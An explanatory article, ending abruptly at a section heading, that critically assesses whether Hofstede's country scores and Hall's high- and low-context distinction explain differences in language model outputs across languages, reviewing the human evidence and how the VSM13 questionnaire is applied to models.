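# Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions and Hall's High- and Low-Context Communication as Explanations of Cross-Cultural Differences in AI Outputs

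## What Hofstede and Hall proposed, and how it is applied to AI

Research on how societies differ in values and communication still takes much of its vocabulary from two bodies of work from the second half of the twentieth century. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, gave countries numerical scores on a small set of values. Edward T. Hall, an American anthropologist, distinguished messages with most of their meaning in the words from messages that depend on what the parties already share. Researchers now use both ideas to explain why a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers differently in Japanese than in English, or changes its answers when a user mentions being from India.

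### Hofstede's country scores

Hofstede founded IBM Europe's personnel research department in 1965. Between 1967 and 1973 he surveyed employees' values across the company's subsidiaries and collected about 117,000 sets of answers. Because everyone worked for the same company, he could hope that differences between national offices reflected the country rather than the employer. He published the results in 1980.

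Hofstede analyzed countries rather than individuals, averaging the answers to each question within each country. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, to find groups of questions whose national averages rose and fell together. Each group became a dimension, and each country received a score on it, roughly from 0 to 100. According to the online Geert Hofstede exhibition, he saw countries only as "a convenient proxy for societies".

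A dimension found this way describes countries, so a country's score does not measure any individual who lives there. For example, even if employees in countries that want more free time on average also want more freedom in their work on average, we can't infer that a particular Dane who wants more free time also wants more freedom.

Four dimensions came mostly from the IBM data. A fifth, long-term orientation, grew out of work with the psychologist Michael Bond in the 1980s, and Michael Minkov later found a sixth, indulgence, in the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs. The full set is:

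- Power distance: how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect unequal power.
- Individualism–collectivism: how far a society expects people to look after themselves or to belong to loyal groups.
- Masculinity–femininity: how far a society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material reward over cooperation, modesty and care for the weak. (The publisher of the scores has since renamed it.)
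- Uncertainty avoidance: how little ambiguity a society tolerates, and how strongly it prefers fixed rules.
- Long-term orientation: how far a society values adaptation for the future over keeping to tradition.
- Indulgence–restraint: how freely social norms let people enjoy life and satisfy their desires.

Studies of AI rely most on individualism–collectivism (IDV), a single scale on which low scores indicate collectivism and high scores individualism. In an individualist society, ties between people are loose, and adults are expected to take care of themselves and their immediate families. People in a collectivist society belong to tight groups, often extended families, whose members support one another and stay loyal in conflicts with outsiders. In the widely cited figures, the United States scores 91, Australia 90 and Malaysia 26.

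The Culture Factor, the firm that publishes the current scores, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that they started from the 1967–1973 surveys and have since changed with new questionnaires and samples. Two papers that both cite "Hofstede's score" for a country may therefore be using different numbers. Critics also dispute what the individualism index measures. *Individualism-Collectivism* (2025) concludes that it overstates individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia.

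### Hall's high- and low-context messages

Hall came to the subject from fieldwork and several years at the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute. In *The Silent Language*, Hall (1959) treated culture itself as a form of communication, most of it unspoken. In one example, a wife knows what sort of evening she and her husband will have from the way he comes home, hangs up his coat and says "Hi". In another, an American mission's talks in Greece stalled, partly because the Americans were proud of being outspoken and the Greek officials took outspokenness for a lack of finesse.

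The terms "high-context" and "low-context" came seventeen years later, in *Beyond Culture* (1976). *From Class to Culture* (Oliver, 2016) quotes Hall's definition. In a high-context message, much of the meaning is in the setting or already known to the people involved, and the words add little. In a low-context message, "the mass of the information is vested in the explicit code". Hall gives the example of twins who grew up together and can communicate in very few words, and contrasts them with two lawyers in a courtroom, who have to spell everything out.

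Hall first applied the distinction to relationships and settings, then extended it to whole cultures. *Understanding Cultural Differences*, a later book he wrote with Mildred Reed Hall, classes the Japanese, Arabs and Mediterranean peoples as high-context because they keep up dense networks of family, friends and colleagues and so already know most of what they need. It classes Americans, Germans, Swiss and Scandinavians as low-context. The support for this grouping is anecdotal. For example, Japanese colleagues once asked the Halls, at short notice, to name suitable participants for a conference. The Halls first wanted to know what the conference was about, and the colleagues read this as obstruction.

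Hall gave descriptions and examples of this kind and never scored countries; other people added the rankings. Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011), in *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, reviewed the research that used such country classifications and found that most of it rested on inadequate evidence and that its findings often contradicted one another. Hall noted that Japanese speakers sometimes switch to a pointedly low-context manner. Oliver adds that the British sociologist Basil Bernstein had earlier drawn nearly the same distinction, between "restricted" and "elaborated" codes, and tied it to social class. Hall mostly leaves out class, region and occupation and writes about "the Japanese" and "the Americans".

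For Hall and Hall, a move to formal address lowers the context. An American boss becomes formal to show annoyance, and Japanese colleagues start the day with honorifics and drop them if things go well. Yet AI researchers often count politeness as a high-context sign. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) combines indirectness and imposition mitigation (apologies, softened requests and other wording that eases the burden on the reader) into one measure of high-context style, while acknowledging that imposition mitigation comes from politeness theory, a separate tradition. The two may well go together in real correspondence, but greater formality alone does not make a model more high-context in Hall's sense.

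The email study also gives the usual reason for linking Hall to Hofstede. People in a tightly knit, collectivist society share more background knowledge, so they can hint and still be understood. This link is plausible, and predictions about AI depend on it because Hofstede's scores summarise answers about work and values and don't measure how people phrase a refusal.

### How cultural habits could reach a language model

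A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the values so that the program gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. At this stage the model learns to continue text but has no consistent style of its own. The developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which involves supplying examples of good answers, having people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and adjusting the model towards the preferred kind. When someone types a prompt, the model builds its reply piece by piece, using the probabilities it learned in both stages.

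Culture could enter at several points. If Japanese writers on the web tend to open a disagreement with an acknowledgement, a model trained on their text is likely to do the same when prompted in Japanese. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents conversing in 16 languages, assumes that training text inherits the habits of the communities that wrote it, and that for Japanese these include indirectness, consensus-seeking and deference to rank. Post-training can push in another direction. If a company writes its guidelines in English and hires judges who like frank answers, its model may become franker in every language.

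Models also learn from what people write *about* a culture, which may differ from what its members write or believe. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on personal dilemmas and compared the answers with WVS data. Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries in that data, at 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, but all three models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than the survey would predict. Jeripity Venkata suspects that old stereotypes in the training text are the cause, though this is a guess because the study looked only at outputs. Textbooks and business guides have repeated Hofstede's and Hall's descriptions for decades, and models have very probably been trained on them, so a model whose outputs fit the theory might be repeating those descriptions.

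Researchers usually use the theories to evaluate a finished model's answers or to interpret differences found in an experiment. *CALM* (2026) instead builds Hall's distinction into a model's design, where a component called "contextuality" steers parts of the network towards features such as redundancy and implied meaning.

### Language, stated country and maker

"The model behaves differently across cultures" can mean that its answers change with the language of the prompt, the country the user claims to be from, or the country of the company that built it. Many experiments mix these factors, as does a user in Osaka who writes in English to an American model about a Japanese workplace.

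Jeripity Venkata separates language from stated country with four versions of each dilemma: in English, in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that same sentence. Comparing the last two holds the stated country fixed and changes only the language. The separation turned out to matter. With the country held fixed, the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards collectivist advice and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards individualist advice, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. A study that averaged over the three models could have reported that language does nothing. (Nigeria shows a limit of the method, because there the study's local language was English.)

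The effect of the maker's country is harder to isolate. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models, prompting each group in its "native" language, and found that the differences between them followed the trends in Hofstede's scores for the two countries. But because the two groups were prompted in different languages, the differences could come from the maker, the language, or both. Testing both groups in both languages would help separate these effects. The comparison also kept only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, so some difference was guaranteed and only its direction needs explaining.

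Languages do not correspond one-to-one with countries. A Spanish prompt that specifies no country could come from Mexico, Spain or Los Angeles, and Hofstede's scheme has no score for Spanish.

### One false fact in two languages

In an invented example, a user preparing a slide for a department head writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a model to polish the sentence. They send the request once in English and once in Japanese, without mentioning their own country. In English, the model replies, "That's wrong. The capital is Canberra, and here is the corrected sentence." The Japanese reply translates as, "Thank you for sharing the draft. Sydney is certainly the city most people think of. It may be worth looking at Canberra once more, so that your department head can present the slide with confidence."

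The second reply is less assertive because it never states outright that the user is wrong, and more indirect because the user has to infer the correction. It also frames the mistake in relational terms, as something that affects the department head. Hofstede's and Hall's theories predict only some of these differences, and each predicts different ones, though a reader who knows a little cross-cultural theory will probably attribute all three to a "high-context, collectivist culture."

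| Feature of the Japanese reply | Individualism–collectivism | High and low context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less assertiveness | Follows only if concern for group harmony discourages open contradiction | No direct prediction; a brief hint can be quite firm |
| More indirectness | No direct prediction; the dimension concerns loyalties, not wording | Predicted |
| More relational framing | Predicted | No direct prediction; talk that spells out relationships is itself explicit |

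Hofstede's other dimensions complicate the first row. Japan's masculinity score of 95 is among the highest of any country, and that dimension partly measures assertiveness, so someone who had found a blunt Japanese reply could also have used Hofstede to explain it.

Hall's theory is also ambiguous about what determines context. He treated it both as a property of national cultures and as a product of what two parties share, as with the twins and the lawyers. Studies of AI nearly always adopt the first view, which implies that the Japanese reply should leave more unsaid. On the second view, the model should be explicit in every language, because a user and a chatbot meeting for the first time share almost nothing.

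*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides a real counterpart to this example. It tested how seven models respond to factual errors. When the models pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of the responses were only indirect, and four of the seven models used explicit refutation less often in these languages than in English. The paper notes that this fits Hall's description of high-context cultures.

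### What a theory must do to explain the difference

Showing that a theory fits a difference already observed is a weak test. To explain the two replies about Canberra, a theory should have predicted the difference in advance, naming the dimension, the direction of the effect and the expected order of the languages. Hofstede's work on people has faced the same problem. He had used one case study several times to show that his scores can predict. *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis* (McSweeney, 2010) checked that case study against other evidence and found that it had neither explanatory nor predictive power.

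Applying the theory to AI also requires an account of how the model acquires a cultural pattern, and different accounts predict different outputs. If the model learned indirectness from Japanese text, the indirectness should already be present before post-training and should fade when the same user writes in English. If the model is relying on a stereotype of Japan, an English prompt that includes "I am from Japan" should be enough to make its response indirect.

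Finally, the theory has to explain the differences better than its rivals, some of which are more mundane. Written Japanese has conventions of politeness, and a model could follow them without having anything like a collectivist value. A model may also have less training text in some languages and hedge because it gives the correct fact a lower probability there, which seems a serious possibility for Yoruba. A language like Icelandic could help distinguish these explanations, because it has few speakers and little text online but belongs to the part of Europe that Hall called low-context. If Hall's account is right, a model should correct the slide more bluntly in Icelandic than in Japanese. If hedging comes from sparse training data, the Icelandic reply should be more hesitant.

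## Studies of people: do country scores predict how directly they speak?

A country's individualism score should predict how bluntly people there correct a mistake before it is used to predict how bluntly a model does so in their language. Hofstede's survey did not test whether it does. As Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier explain in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), his individualism questions were about work, specifically how much employees valued personal time and choice, and how much they valued job security and training. Other researchers supplied the reasoning that links those answers to how directly people speak.

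### From a collectivist society to an indirect sentence

The reasoning starts with two "self-construals", or ways people see themselves, which the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama described in 1991. People with an independent self-construal see themselves as separate individuals and explain their actions by their own thoughts and feelings. People with an interdependent one see themselves as part of a set of relationships and act largely on what the others in those relationships seem to think and feel. According to Markus and Kitayama, independent people try to be unique, pursue their own goals and say what they mean, while interdependent people try to fit in, keep to their proper place, work out what others are thinking and be indirect.

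Hinting works only if the listener can fill in what the speaker leaves out, so a wish to fit in isn't enough. The argument therefore borrows Hall's idea of shared background, which Oliver discusses alongside Bernstein's restricted codes. Bernstein's examples of groups that can leave most things unsaid include combat units and circles of adolescent friends. Such groups exist everywhere, which weakens the argument because it shows that shared background does not require a collectivist nation.

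People also need a reason to hint. In the best-known version of their politeness theory (1987), Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that everyone wants to keep "face", meaning that they want others to approve of them and not impose on them. Criticisms, requests and refusals threaten face, so speakers soften them or, when the threat is serious, only hint. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, in *Conversing Across Cultures* (2003), give the example of a colleague who looks down, shuffles her papers, names serious faults in a proposal and then calls its ideas "very interesting". A listener who attends to face hears a bad review rather than the mixed one her words literally convey. If collectivists care more about harmony, they should both give and notice more of these hints.

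Brown and Levinson's account of indirectness conflicts with Hall's. Brown and Levinson measure a threat to face by adding the social distance between speaker and listener, the listener's power over the speaker, and how large an imposition the culture considers the act to be. The greater the threat, the more indirectly people speak, so they should hint most to strangers and superiors. On Hall's account, they should hint most to intimates, who already know what is left unsaid. The two accounts therefore lead to opposite predictions for a chatbot and a first-time user.

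William Gudykunst and Stella Ting-Toomey made the link to individualism explicit in 1988, proposing that low-context communication predominates in individualist cultures and high-context communication in collectivist ones. In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values* (1996), Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues argued that a country's collectivism affects speech both directly, through norms about how to behave, and indirectly, through the self-construals and personal values that its members acquire as they grow up. Some earlier findings supported this account. For example, Min-Sun Kim and Steven Wilson had found that people in individualist cultures judged direct requests the most effective way to get what they wanted, while people in collectivist cultures judged them the least effective.

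Gudykunst and colleagues also equate low-context speech with following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (roughly, say enough, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear) and hold that high-context speech departs from them. This is hard to reconcile with Grice's purpose, which was to explain how hints work. A listener who hears an apparently irrelevant reply assumes that the speaker is cooperating and uses that assumption to work out what they meant. Japanese and American listeners could both do this while disagreeing about when a hint is polite.

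### Where assertiveness belongs

Hofstede counted assertiveness under masculinity, and a country can score high or low on masculinity whatever its individualism score is. So even if collectivists speak less directly, it doesn't follow that they speak less firmly.

Hofstede's individualism and masculinity scores lead to opposite predictions about whether Japanese speakers are more assertive than Americans, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. In the older figures, Japan scores 46 on individualism and the United States 91, which suggests that Japanese speakers will be less assertive. But Japan scores 95 on masculinity and the United States 62, which suggests the opposite. Sweden has the reverse conflict, with a high individualism score (71) and a low masculinity score (5).

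One reply is that masculinity concerns ambition, not manner of speaking. A Japanese manager can compete hard for a promotion and still phrase every refusal softly. This reply seems right, but it means Hofstede's scheme has no score for assertive speech.

The GLOBE project, which surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies and published its main results in 2004, measured assertiveness as a separate dimension, defined as how assertive, confrontational and aggressive people are with one another. Managers rated both how assertive their society is and how assertive it should be. Japanese managers rated Japan at about 3.6 on a seven-point scale, among the lowest ratings of any society, but put the ideal at about 5.6, among the highest. A researcher could therefore cite GLOBE as evidence that Japan is unassertive or that it values assertiveness, depending on which rating they used.

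Swedish managers also placed their society near the bottom for assertiveness in practice, though Hofstede scores Sweden as individualist and Hall classes Scandinavians as low-context. People can apparently be explicit without being forceful. So a study that finds a model hedging more in one language has not yet shown that the model is more indirect in that language, and is even further from showing that it is more collectivist.

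### One questionnaire in four countries

Gudykunst and colleagues tested their chain on 753 students: 283 in the United States, 192 in Japan, 168 in Korea and 110 in Australia. The students rated themselves on more than 150 statements about how they communicate, along with statements about their self-construals and values. The researchers used the communication statements to derive eight styles, including openness, precision, sensitivity to others and indirectness. Typical statements for indirectness were "I communicate in an indirect fashion" and "When pressed for an opinion, I respond with an ambiguous position".

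Country made no significant difference to indirectness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans averaged 3.41, the Japanese 3.40, the Australians 3.48 and the Koreans 3.65. The gap between Americans and Koreans is about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Country scores were no better at predicting sensitivity, the style that covers tact and keeping harmony. The Koreans had the lowest average, although all four groups were within 0.16 points of each other.

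Some other styles weakly followed the predicted pattern. Openness was higher in the two individualist countries taken together, and country explained about 5% of the variation. The largest effect was the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They expected collectivists to feel more positive about silence, but the Americans and Australians liked it more. They suggested afterwards that people in collectivist cultures use silence to convey bad news and so need not enjoy it. That is plausible, but the opposite result would have fit the theory even more easily.

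The students' self-construal, or how they saw themselves, predicted how they described their communication style much better than their country did. Self-construal explained 13% of the variation in indirectness, 31% in precision and 33% in sensitivity, while personal values explained only 1% of the variation in indirectness. Within each of the four countries, students with a stronger independent self-construal described themselves as less indirect.

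This supports part of the chain, though not quite the part people usually cite. Indirectness had a correlation of −0.34 with the independent self-construal and only 0.21 with the interdependent one. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) So indirectness was more closely linked to a weaker sense of independence than to a stronger sense of being bound to a group. In an earlier study of ethnic groups in Hawaii, Theodore Singelis and William Brown had instead found that high-context communication was related to the interdependent self-construal but not to the independent one.

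Gudykunst and colleagues pointed out that their samples hardly differed in the way the theory requires, and they did not conclude that national culture is irrelevant. The Koreans had the most interdependent self-construals, at 4.68, followed by the Australians at 4.49, the Japanese at 4.40 and the Americans at 4.37. If Japanese students are about as interdependent as American ones, the theory gives no reason to expect them to be more indirect. This explanation preserves the theory, but it means that country scores can't be relied on to predict how a particular group of people will speak, which is what researchers studying AI want to use them for.

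Self-ratings could hide a real national difference, which is a better reason not to read too much into the missing country effect. A Korean student who decides whether she communicates "in an indirect fashion" presumably compares herself with other Koreans. If everyone around her hints, she may give herself a middling score even if an Australian would find her very indirect. Emails that Japanese and American professionals wrote without AI are a better place to look for a national difference.

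Self-ratings can also inflate the relation with self-construal, because the same student answers both sets of questions in one sitting and two of the communication statements came from a questionnaire on interdependent self-construal. The 13% should therefore count as an upper estimate.

### At work and outside it

The psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire in 1997 that measures only indirectness. It asks people how much they look for hidden meanings in what others say, and how much others need to do the same to understand them. Koreans scored as more indirect than Americans, as the chain predicts.

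Sanchez-Burks and colleagues thought that a single comparison of this kind cannot show where the difference comes from. Their rival explanation, which they call Protestant relational ideology, is that Calvinist Protestants in early America believed people should keep personal feeling out of work, and that this norm survived after its religious basis faded. If so, Americans should pay less attention to hints and feelings at work than elsewhere, and East Asians should show no such drop. Individualism does not predict this pattern because it does not distinguish work from other settings.

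In their first experiment, 55 American, 59 Chinese and 47 Korean business students read a note that conveyed a very poor evaluation in very kind words, then guessed the ratings behind it. The note ended with "Good job!", though the ratings averaged 3.14 out of 9. Americans guessed 6.24 when they believed the note was a work appraisal and 5.86 when they believed it was a friend's report on a personality test, so they missed more of the criticism at work. In the same two conditions, the Chinese guessed 6.44 and 6.38, and the Koreans 6.00 and 6.26. All three groups took the note far too literally, and the East Asians were no better than the Americans at recognizing the implied criticism. An American had written the note, which may have helped the Americans and makes this a poor comparison of countries.

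The next two experiments used Holtgraves's questionnaire and asked each person to answer about either someone they knew only from work or someone they knew only outside it. In the first of these, with 35 Americans, 58 Koreans and 59 Chinese, there was no significant overall difference between countries. At work the Americans were clearly less indirect than both other groups, and outside work they weren't. Only 17 or 18 Americans answered each version, but the result came back in a larger sample of 82 European American and 137 East Asian students at one American university:

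| Average indirectness | With someone from work | With someone outside work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

Assuming about half of each group answered each version, the gap at work is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Outside work, it is close to zero and slightly reversed.

The students in this larger sample also filled in a questionnaire on collectivism, which allowed a direct test of its role. The East Asians scored higher (5.20 against 4.83), and once the researchers adjusted for this, the overall difference in indirectness was no longer significant. This supports the usual chain of explanation, but only modestly, since individual collectivism correlated with indirectness at only 0.13. The adjustment did not change the difference between work and leisure. Individualism, which Hofstede treats as the other end of the same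 scale, did not differ between the groups and had no reliable relation to indirectness.

The last experiment is the nearest human parallel to a prompt-language effect. The participants were 151 Thai employees of two American companies in Thailand, all of whom said they were equally fluent in Thai and English. Some got the questionnaire in Thai and some in English. Those who answered in English reported being less indirect at work than outside it, as Americans do, while those who answered in Thai reported no difference. The researchers interpret this as the language bringing a cultural frame to mind. It might be something narrower, since these people used English for an American employer and may simply have described how they behave in English at the office. (More people returned the Thai questionnaire than the English one, 83% against 54%, so the two groups may also have differed from the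 start.)

For AI, the setting may matter as much as the country. Many tests of models use emails to a manager, feedback to a colleague or advice about a job. If models reproduce these human habits, the contrast between English and Korean should be large in such tasks and smaller when the user is writing to a friend, a difference that individualism scores don't predict.

### Reviews of the evidence for Hall

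Hall's scheme has some direct support from survey research. Donghoon Kim and colleagues compared American, Chinese and Korean managers on 16 statements derived from Hall's work, and the three groups differed on 15. The American managers had the lowest overall score, as Hall would have predicted. But many of the statements concerned social ties, responsibility and avoiding confrontation, so the results do not necessarily show that the groups differ in how much they put into words.

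Peter Cardon's 2008 review covered 224 articles published in business and technical communication journals between 1990 and 2006. Articles on intercultural communication cited Hall's theory more often than any other. Researchers had derived many claims from it, but few had tested any. When they did, many of the claims failed, and Cardon singled out those about directness. This is a problem for research on AI, because directness is the part of Hall's theory it uses most.

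Kittler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the country rankings three years later, calling them flawed or "at best, very limited". Neither review shows that people in different countries are equally direct. Some of the contradictory results may come from bad measures, and a theory that has been poorly tested may still be true. But a paper that cites Hall as established knowledge about Japanese or German speech relies on a classification whose evidence both reviews found inadequate.

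### Are the collectivist countries collectivist?

The chain also depends on people in "collectivist" countries holding more collectivist views than Americans do. Oyserman and colleagues tested this by pooling 50 studies published since 1980, each of which gave the same questionnaire to North Americans and people elsewhere. They measured each gap in standard deviations, calling gaps under 0.4 small and gaps over 0.7 large.

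Americans scored higher on individualism than Japanese respondents by 0.25 and Koreans by 0.39. On collectivism, Americans scored 0.06 higher than the Japanese and did not differ significantly from the Koreans, although the theory predicts that they would score lower than both. The results for mainland China did fit the theory, with Americans 0.46 higher on individualism and 0.66 lower on collectivism. Researchers who treat Japan, Korea and China as one collectivist bloc hide real differences in the data.

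The results for Japan also depended heavily on which questions the questionnaires included. Americans scored 0.82 higher than the Japanese on individualism when the questions covered personal privacy, but 0.66 lower when they left out personal uniqueness. The gap between Americans and Japanese was 0.39 on questionnaires that counted direct communication as part of individualism, compared with 0.13 on the others. Using the first kind to show that individualism predicts directness is partly circular, because the individualism score already includes directness.

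Oyserman and colleagues found another problem with a single scale from collectivism to individualism. Across 46 countries, a country's difference from the United States in individualism was almost unrelated to its difference in collectivism. Respondents in many Latin American countries scored higher than Americans on both.

Most of the people in these studies were undergraduates, who are richer and better educated than most people in their countries and may be more individualist. The studies also varied so much that Oyserman and colleagues warn against generalising from most of the averages. So the figures don't prove that Japan is as individualist as America. But for two decades psychologists had attributed differences between Japanese and American subjects to collectivism, usually without measuring it, and the existing measurements gave this explanation little support.

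### From country averages to individuals

Hofstede compared countries, and most of the studies above compared individuals. Assuming that a pattern across countries also holds across individuals is the ecological fallacy. The table shows how wrong this assumption can be, using invented scores for collectivism and indirectness, in that order, for three people in each of three countries.

| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
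| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| C | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |

Across the country averages, collectivism predicts indirectness perfectly, and each extra point of collectivism goes with an extra point of indirectness. Within each country the correlation is perfectly negative, so the most collectivist person is the most direct. When all nine people are pooled regardless of country, the correlation is exactly zero.

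Suppose schools in country C teach everyone an elaborate, roundabout style, which makes the whole population less direct. The most group-minded people in C might still be the bluntest, because they spend their time among relatives they don't need to be careful with. Someone who knew only the country averages would wrongly advise a visitor to expect hints from the most devoted family members.

The students in the four-country study show the opposite mismatch. Self-construal predicted indirectness among individuals in every country, but average indirectness was nearly the same across countries. A pattern among countries therefore doesn't establish the same pattern among individuals, or the reverse. A language model's reply is neither a national average nor a person, and researchers who use languages to represent countries are even further from what Hofstede measured.

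How much this matters depends on how alike people within a country are. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman estimated this in 2016 from 558 studies that had used Hofstede's kind of values, and found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries and about 20% between them. Suppose that values follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country, and that two countries differ widely in collectivism, with one a standard deviation above the average for all countries and the other a standard deviation below it, measured by the spread of country averages. If one person is picked at random from each, the person from the more collectivist country will be the less collectivist of the two about 24% of the time. The closer the two countries' averages are, the closer this figure gets to 50%.

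Country is even more weakly related to how people speak than to their values. If country explains 20% of the variation in people's values, the correlation between the two is about 0.45. If country predicted self-construal equally well, and affected indirectness only through it, we could multiply 0.45 by the 0.34 that Gudykunst and colleagues found (ignoring its sign). The result is about 0.15, so country would explain about 2% of the variation in how indirect people say they are. This rough calculation leaves out norms that affect everyone in a country, however they see themselves. Those norms may be the more promising explanation, particularly for models, which learn from what people write and have no upbringing to give them a self-construal. If so, the differences come from conventions of speech, which Hofstede's questions about jobs don't measure.

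### McSweeney's attack and Hofstede's defence

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in the journal *Human Relations* that Hofstede's scores, which the discussion so far has taken as given, don't measure national culture.

McSweeney first questioned the sample. The 117,000 questionnaires came from two rounds of surveys in many countries, but fewer than 200 employees took part in 15 of the 40 countries in the original analysis. The first survey in Pakistan had 37 respondents, and the only one in Singapore had 58.

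Larger samples would not have solved the deeper problem, which is that Hofstede had to assume that IBM's staff in each country shared a national culture with everyone else there. The research was supposed to find out whether such a uniform culture exists. If it doesn't, the averages describe only IBM employees. Even within IBM, offices in different countries differed in more than nationality. A job at an American computer firm in 1970 meant something different in Pakistan than in Britain, and attracted different people. Employees also knew that management would use the results, and may have answered accordingly. McSweeney added that sorting answers by country will always produce differences between countries, and that this doesn't show that national culture caused them.

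Hofstede replied in the same journal later that year. He agreed that surveys shouldn't be the only way to study culture and that nations aren't ideal units, but said they are often the only units with comparable data. His main point was that he had measured differences between countries and had never claimed to describe whole national cultures from IBM's staff. Measuring differences only requires samples that are equivalent to one another. If IBM's engineers are unusual in the same way everywhere, that cancels out when we subtract one country's score from another's. He also held that with groups this homogeneous, even 50 people per country would give nearly the same result.

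Hofstede had kept only questions on which the countries' order was stable across both survey rounds. Outside IBM, later surveys of pilots, civil servants and consumers had reproduced the dimensions, and the scores correlated with many things that IBM had no influence over, such as national wealth. He titled his paper "Dimensions Do Not Exist", meaning that a dimension is a tool for making sense of data and should be judged by whether it predicts.

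This answers the complaint about samples well, because 37 unrepresentative employees are unlikely to produce stable correlations with independent national statistics by chance. It is weaker evidence about causes, because individualism scores rise with wealth and so will also correlate with anything else that varies with wealth, such as schooling or city life. The argument about equivalent samples also assumes that IBM's staff were unusual in the same way in every country, which McSweeney had given reasons to doubt. And by Hofstede's own standard, showing that a score predicts a country's wealth does not yet show that it predicts how people there phrase a criticism.

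### The scores change

Part of Hofstede's reply was that national differences had centuries-old roots, so data from around 1970 would stay useful. Countries' ranking on individualism has since changed a great deal.

Minkov, who had added the sixth dimension to Hofstede's model, came to think that the original individualism index was faulty. He and his colleagues surveyed more than 50,000 people in 56 countries and built a new one. In October 2023, The Culture Factor used research by Minkov and Anneli Kaasa to replace its individualism scores. The same update replaced the long-term orientation scores but not the masculinity scores, so Japan still scores 95 on masculinity.

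| Country | Older individualism score | Score since 2023 | Americans' individualism compared with this country, in Oyserman and colleagues | Americans' collectivism compared with this country, in Oyserman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 91 | 60 | – | – |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | 0.25 higher | 0.06 higher |
| China | 20 | 43 | 0.46 higher | 0.66 lower |

Japan's individualism score has gone from 45 points below that of the United States to 2 points above it. China's is still lower, but the gap has shrunk from 71 points to 17. Since the new scores come from different questions and different people, the change doesn't show that Japanese people became more individualist or Americans less so. It may only mean that the old questions about personal time and job security measured individualism poorly. Either way, the new ranking fits the pooled questionnaires better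 than the old one did, at least in separating China from Japan.

An AI study that predicts more indirect or more group-minded answers in Japanese because Japan is collectivist is therefore relying on the older individualism scores. Under the current scores, individualism predicts no noticeable difference between Japanese and American answers. If a model does hint more in Japanese, something else must explain it, such as the conventions of written Japanese. Individualism still predicts a difference between English and Chinese answers that a study could test, but the prediction is much weaker than it was under the older scores.

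## Giving Hofstede's questionnaire to language models

Hofstede's scores describe groups of people, but anyone can download the questionnaire they are based on and give it to a language model. Researchers have been doing this since at least 2023 to find out whose values a model's answers resemble. The current version, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM13), has 24 questions on values, four for each of the six dimensions, and six more about the respondent. Researchers ask a model the 24 questions many times, average the answers to each, use the formulas in the manual to turn the averages into six scores, and compare these with a country's published scores. If the model's scores are close to the American ones, researchers usually conclude that the model is culturally American.

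### How four answers become a score

Individualism depends on four of the questions. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people to imagine an ideal job and rate how important it would be to have each of these:

- time for their personal or home life (item 1)
- security of employment (item 4)
- interesting work (item 6)
- a job that their family and friends respect (item 9)

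A rating of 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance", so lower numbers mean that people care more. The formula is:

Individualism = 35 × (item 4 − item 1) + 35 × (item 9 − item 6) + C

Each item in the formula stands for its average rating, and C is a constant the researcher chooses. The score rises when people care more about free time than about security, and when they care more about interesting work than about their family's respect for it. The table applies the formula to invented averages, with C set to 0.

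| Invented case | Item 1 | Item 4 | Item 6 | Item 9 | Individualism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 56 |
| Security matters half a point less | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Everything matters half a point less | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 56 |

A half-point change in the average for one item moves the individualism score by 17.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the current scores of the United States (60) and China (43). The score of a model that gives the same answer every time can easily move further. If a small change of wording shifts its answer on a single item from "very important" to "of moderate importance", its score changes by 35 points. In the last row, the score stays the same even though all four averages have moved, because the formula uses only differences between items. A general tendency to choose answers near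 one end of the scale therefore has no effect on the individualism score, as long as it affects all four items equally.

None of the four individualism items is about how people speak. The closest of the 24 questions is about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and it counts towards power distance. A model's individualism score measures its stated job preferences. Using that score to explain a softly worded correction about Canberra requires the whole chain of reasoning from values to speech, which was weak even for people.

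Other items make little sense for a program. The uncertainty avoidance score depends partly on questions about the respondent's health and how often they feel nervous, and the long-term orientation score depends partly on how proud they are to be a citizen of their country. Researchers usually reword such questions to get an answer, for example by asking about "the average person", but the model is then predicting what other people would say. If the prompt doesn't mention a country, it is also unclear which people the question is about.

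### The constant

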